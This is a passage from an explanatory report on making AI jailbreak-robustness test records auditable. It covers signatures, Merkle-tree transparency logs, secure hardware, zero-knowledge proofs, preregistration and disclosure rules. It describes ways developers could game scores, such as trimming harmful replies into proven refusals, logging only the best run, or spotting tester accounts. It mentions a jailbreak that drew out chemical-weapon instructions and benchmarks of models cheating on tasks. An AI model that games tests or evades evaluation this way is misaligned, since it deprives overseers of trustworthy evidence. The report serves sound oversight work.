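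Each mark needs a date and a link to the result that prompted it. A buyer who relied on Heron's 79% can then check whether the stronger attack was already public when they signed the contract.

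## How a history can be made auditable

An outsider who wants to rely on Heron's history has to check four separate claims:

- **Unaltered:** the records still contain what the testers originally entered.
- **Computed as stated:** the weights with the recorded hash really produced the replies behind the score.
- **Complete:** the history includes the bad results as well as the good ones.
- **Valid:** the test measures resistance to attacks that matter.

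Cryptography can show almost conclusively whether a record has changed, and methods for tying a score to a specific set of weights are improving. It can only partly help establish that the record is complete, and it can't help establish that the scores are valid.

### Signatures and transparency logs

A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since.

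The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a signing tool for AI models in 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Developers can use it with Sigstore, a free service, so that they don't have to protect a private key for years. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and the signature goes into a public log. A tester could sign a robustness record in the same way.

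Heron's developer could still sign a new version of an old record and throw the original away. The registry can keep its records in a transparency log, where anyone can detect a change or deletion. Browsers have used such logs for years to catch wrongly issued website certificates.

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the records into one. Suppose the log has four records, r₁ to r₄, and r₂ is Heron 1.1's result on suite B. The log computes a hash for each record, h₁ to h₄, then joins the hashes in pairs (written ‖) and hashes them again:

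$$h_{12}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34})$$

If the developer changes Heron 1.1's recorded attack success rate (ASR) from 43% to 33%, h₂, h₁₂ and the root all change. A buyer who saved the root last year will see that the new root doesn't match.

The buyer can check that the log contains r₂ without having the whole log. The operator supplies h₁ and h₃₄, and the buyer computes h₂, h₁₂ and the root in turn. With a million records, the buyer would need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

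When the operator adds a fifth record, the new root is H(old root ‖ h₅). Anyone who kept the old root can use h₅ to confirm that the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, each consistent on its own, and show one to buyers and the other to regulators. To prevent this, independent witnesses can sign each new root after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Buyers and regulators then accept only roots that several witnesses have signed.

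None of this stops a developer from entering a false record. If the developer invented the 43%, the log will show only that the figure hasn't changed since it was entered.

### Secure hardware

The simplest evidence that a score came from particular weights is a signed statement from the tester, which is only as reliable as the tester. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment instead, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can sign statements about the software it is running. The test works as follows:

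1. The hardware starts an agreed program and signs a hash of it, so both sides can check that it is the right one.
2. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the test code and prompts, all encrypted. Neither side sees the other's material.
3. The program runs the test and issues an attestation that links the hashes of the weights, code and prompts to the result. The attestation goes into a transparency log.
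4. Later, a customer can send questions to a model in similar hardware, which refuses to load weights with a different hash.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's servers with a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). They report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure seems to leave out the extra cost of the secure hardware.

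If Heron 2.0 were that small and each reply had 500 tokens, its 3,696 attempts on suite B would take about 12 days and cost about $107. That would be practical for a major release. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with secure features to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

The prototype ran fixed prompts. In an adaptive test, the attestation should also cover both the judge and the model that writes the attacks. Otherwise it would show that Heron gave these replies, but the score could still be the result of a weak attacker or a lenient judge.

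The hardware can certify that it made the compressed 4-bit copy from the original weights, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the copy can then replace an audit of the original. This is risky for attack scores because compression changed how often some models complied with jailbreaks. The toxicity test gave similar rates for the two versions, 2.4% and 2.6%, but it had only 500 prompts, few of them jailbreaks.

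Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker. Running the test on several makers' hardware would reduce that dependence, but it would expose the weights to more systems, any of which could leak them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on how to verify claims about AI development, adds that such hardware offers limited protection against skilled physical attacks. It also describes current versions as generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

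### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a hardware maker. The developer proves mathematically that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given output, without revealing the weights, and anyone can check the proof.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed bundling such proofs into an attestation for a whole evaluation. They could produce proofs only for small models. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, a proof covering one token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes).

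Proofs have become much faster since then. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which they tested on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system that proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model for about 6 cents.

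| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Overhead compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. At FlashProve's speed, proving all of Heron 2.0's attempts on suite B would take about 10 hours on one GPU if each fitted into 1,024 tokens. The proofs would fill about 70 GB.

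Many attacks wouldn't fit within FlashProve's 1,024-token limit, however. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists this limit, which would rule out most long conversations and tasks with tools, among the system's restrictions. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens, but Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits only open models.

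Both systems also produce proofs for an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point calculations can give slightly different results between runs. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position. The top-ranked token in Sable's integer model matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A proven score therefore applies only to the integer version, so the developer has to either serve that version to customers or show with a paired test that the ordinary version resists attack equally well.

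Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. In a jailbreak test, a harmful reply may begin with a harmless sentence, so a developer could remove the rest and record a resisted attack with a valid proof. Sable's proof, by contrast, covers where the model stopped.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to proving an integer copy because providers don't run one. Song's system records the ordinary calculation and proves a random sample of it. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check may still catch a provider who swaps in a cheaper model, but it could miss a change of a few words, which can be enough to turn a helpful reply into a refusal.

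### Cheaper checks on a sample

An auditor with access to the weights could rerun some of the logged attempts, although the same input doesn't always give exactly the same output. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a prototype that handles this variation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another low-compute method, in which the provider commits to the model's internal calculations with a Merkle tree and reveals parts of them on request. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to generate a full proof.

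Checking a random sample of rows can miss tampering with attack scores, because the scores depend on a few rows. Suppose Heron's developer replaced 20 harmful replies with refusals in the log of 3,696 attempts. An auditor who checked 100 random rows would have only about a 42% chance of finding at least one altered row, and would need to check about 510 rows to have a 95% chance.

FlashProve ties a reply to a set of weights, so an evaluator can confirm that customers are getting the tested model. But even a complete set of proofs wouldn't show that the provider kept the same input filter, and Song also leaves external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next. If a score depends on filters, the provider would have to run them in secure hardware too, or let an inspector check them.

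### Runs that never reach the log

A developer can pass every check described so far and still mislead people by leaving results out. Suppose the true ASR is 21%, and the developer runs the test five times, each with a fresh sample of 200 goals. The lowest of the five results will be about 17.7% on average, and with twenty runs it will be about 15.6%. The developer can then sign and log only the lowest result, and truthfully prove that it came from the right weights.

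Trying different attackers, judges or settings and reporting the most favourable combination could lower the figure much further.

**Preregistration** makes it harder to hide a test result. Before a test, the developer logs a plan that lists the hash of the weights, the suite, the attempt budget, the judge, the number of runs and the due date for results. Every result must cite its plan. If no result appears by the due date, the log shows the plan as overdue, and readers can ask why.

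The developer could still rehearse in private and register a plan only after seeing a good result. An outside tester can prevent this by keeping the goals secret and counting the runs. If several companies share a pool of goals, the steps could be:

1. The tester publishes a hash of a pool of 2,000 goals.
2. The developer logs the hash of the weights and the rest of the plan.
3. A public random number selects 200 goals from the pool.

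The developer can't choose easy goals, and the tester can't choose hard ones for a company it dislikes. If the pool later becomes public, anyone can check it against the hash and repeat the selection.

Developers may also test many checkpoints and release the one with the best score. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but the best score will be partly luck, so the released version needs a fresh test. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists terms that governments might agree on for AI development, including one that would make this selection visible. Developers would deposit cryptographic commitments to all their checkpoints with an independent body, without revealing the weights. An inspector could then ask what happened to the unreleased ones.

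Weaknesses that outsiders find can also be left out of the record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons, but require participants to sign agreements not to disclose their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses that it has fixed. Some other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

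Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to collect these reports and publish summary figures for each model, including how many jailbreaks people found, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. A history of scheduled tests would be much less complete without those figures, since a model could pass every test while its developer privately received a report of a new jailbreak each week.

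### A genuine result from a weak test

South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". Heron 1.1's developer could prove that only 6% of suite A's fixed jailbreaks worked, but the same version failed on 43% of goals when the attacker could adapt.

People have to judge whether the test was good enough, so they need to see the method. The most direct check is to let outsiders attack the same version and add any better attack they find to its record. Specialists can also review the threat model and relabel a sample of replies.

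Agreed standards would help, but *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare between models. GovAI wants developers to report results on shared benchmarks, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. It also wants a new assessment when somebody finds a new weakness, and a separate report for each major deployment, because developers may offer one model with different safeguards to different customers.

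### Who does the testing

Most published results come from the developers' own system cards. Developers can test before release, turn safeguards on and off, and spend far more than most outsiders, but they also decide which results to publish.

Two leading companies have let outside assessors work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

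Assessors inside a company may be able to see test runs that are missing from the public record, which a transparency log cannot reveal. Their usefulness will depend on whether their scope includes those runs and on what the company redacts. An assessor could log a hash of the full report before the company reviews it. A regulator with both versions could later confirm that the redactions were narrow. The public version should mark each redaction as "withheld".

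Independent rankings can be published without a company's permission. Gray Swan, the security firm behind several of the prompt-injection tests above, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks cover cheating on tasks, manipulative design and political bias as well as attacks. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

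Gray Swan has close ties to the AI industry. It supplied an automated attacker for Anthropic's tests and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The results show no obvious favouritism. An Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection, and Google's models did best, although an OpenAI model had the lowest rate of cheating.

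Developers who work with Gray Swan may have trained on attacks similar to those in the tracker. Gray Swan could deal with this by listing its paying customers and stating, for each benchmark, which developers had seen the attacks or earlier versions of them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, some for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and others for general-purpose models.

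The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model fail. The provider's technical file must describe how it measured robustness and include dated and signed test reports. The instructions for use must state the level of robustness that the provider tested and users can expect. This stated level is close to a score, but the Act doesn't specify an attack suite, an attempt budget or a single measure, and it doesn't require a public history. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

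Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make their safeguards robust to jailbreaks, use independent evaluators in many cases and send the Commission a report on each model. They must update the report when the risks change. It should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show a regulator what the test looked like but are too few to check a success rate. The public may see only a summary of the report.

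Six companies have made voluntary commitments under an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in December 2026 that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls might check that a company follows its own testing procedure without measuring how well a model resists attack.

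None of these rules requires a comparable robustness score for every version of a model. A company could meet the European duties with a confidential report based on attacks and a measure it chose itself, then change both for the next model. Regulators could make the existing duties much more useful by asking for the same record each time and requiring companies to run the new tests on the previous version too.

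### Published weaknesses and attackers

Publishing a successful jailbreak lets other people copy it, and a ranking shows them which model to try. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks accounts for the danger of copying by giving a technique the highest discoverability score if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publication alone can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity rating.

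Much of this risk comes from the details of the attack. Testers can keep those details in the restricted part of the log and still publish the score. MLCommons doesn't publish the jailbreaks in its benchmark or name the papers they came from, and Goel and colleagues described them privately to the owners of the systems they tested.

Keeping the attacks secret makes the test harder to judge, because readers can't tell whether they were strong. Publishing them after a delay reduces this problem. Software companies usually get 30, 60 or 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder discusses it publicly, and Goel and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. The deadline also gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw.

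A jailbreak often becomes less dangerous as other tools gain the same abilities. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today.

Delay helps less with open weights, because downloaded copies stay vulnerable. Companies that run those copies can use the time to add filters, but an attacker with a private copy won't. Testers should still publish the score, because people deciding whether to build on the model need to know about the weakness.

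The ranking itself probably helps buyers more than attackers. An attacker can try several models cheaply, as FAR.AI's $58 estimate for Grok 4.5 suggests, and needs only one success. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe to connect to its records would have to run a proper test, which costs much more.

### Scores as targets

Once customers and regulators rely on a score, developers have a strong reason to improve it by any means available. They may train on the test's attacks, tune a filter to its wording or neglect weaknesses it doesn't measure.

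Held-out suites are the usual answer, and MLCommons planned a hidden set of prompts for version 1.0 of its benchmark. But it is difficult to keep a suite hidden from the developer of a hosted model, because the tester has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. A single run may expose the suite to the company it most needs to be hidden from.

The tester could split the suite into batches and use each batch only once, with a few shared goals to link the results. A contract could forbid the developer from keeping the prompts, but an outsider would struggle to check that. Secure hardware of the kind Schnabl and colleagues used offers better protection, because the prompts stay encrypted outside it. Once the hardware can handle large models, the developer could run the same hidden suite on several versions without reading it.

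A provider might also recognise the tester's account and apply stricter safeguards to it. Testers can reduce this risk by repeating some attacks through ordinary customer accounts.

Developers can also game results without a public scorecard. A company that publishes only its own system card can switch to a new test whenever the old one produces embarrassing results, and readers may never learn that it ran the old test again. With a preregistered suite and an outside tester, dropping a test would leave a visible gap in the company's history.
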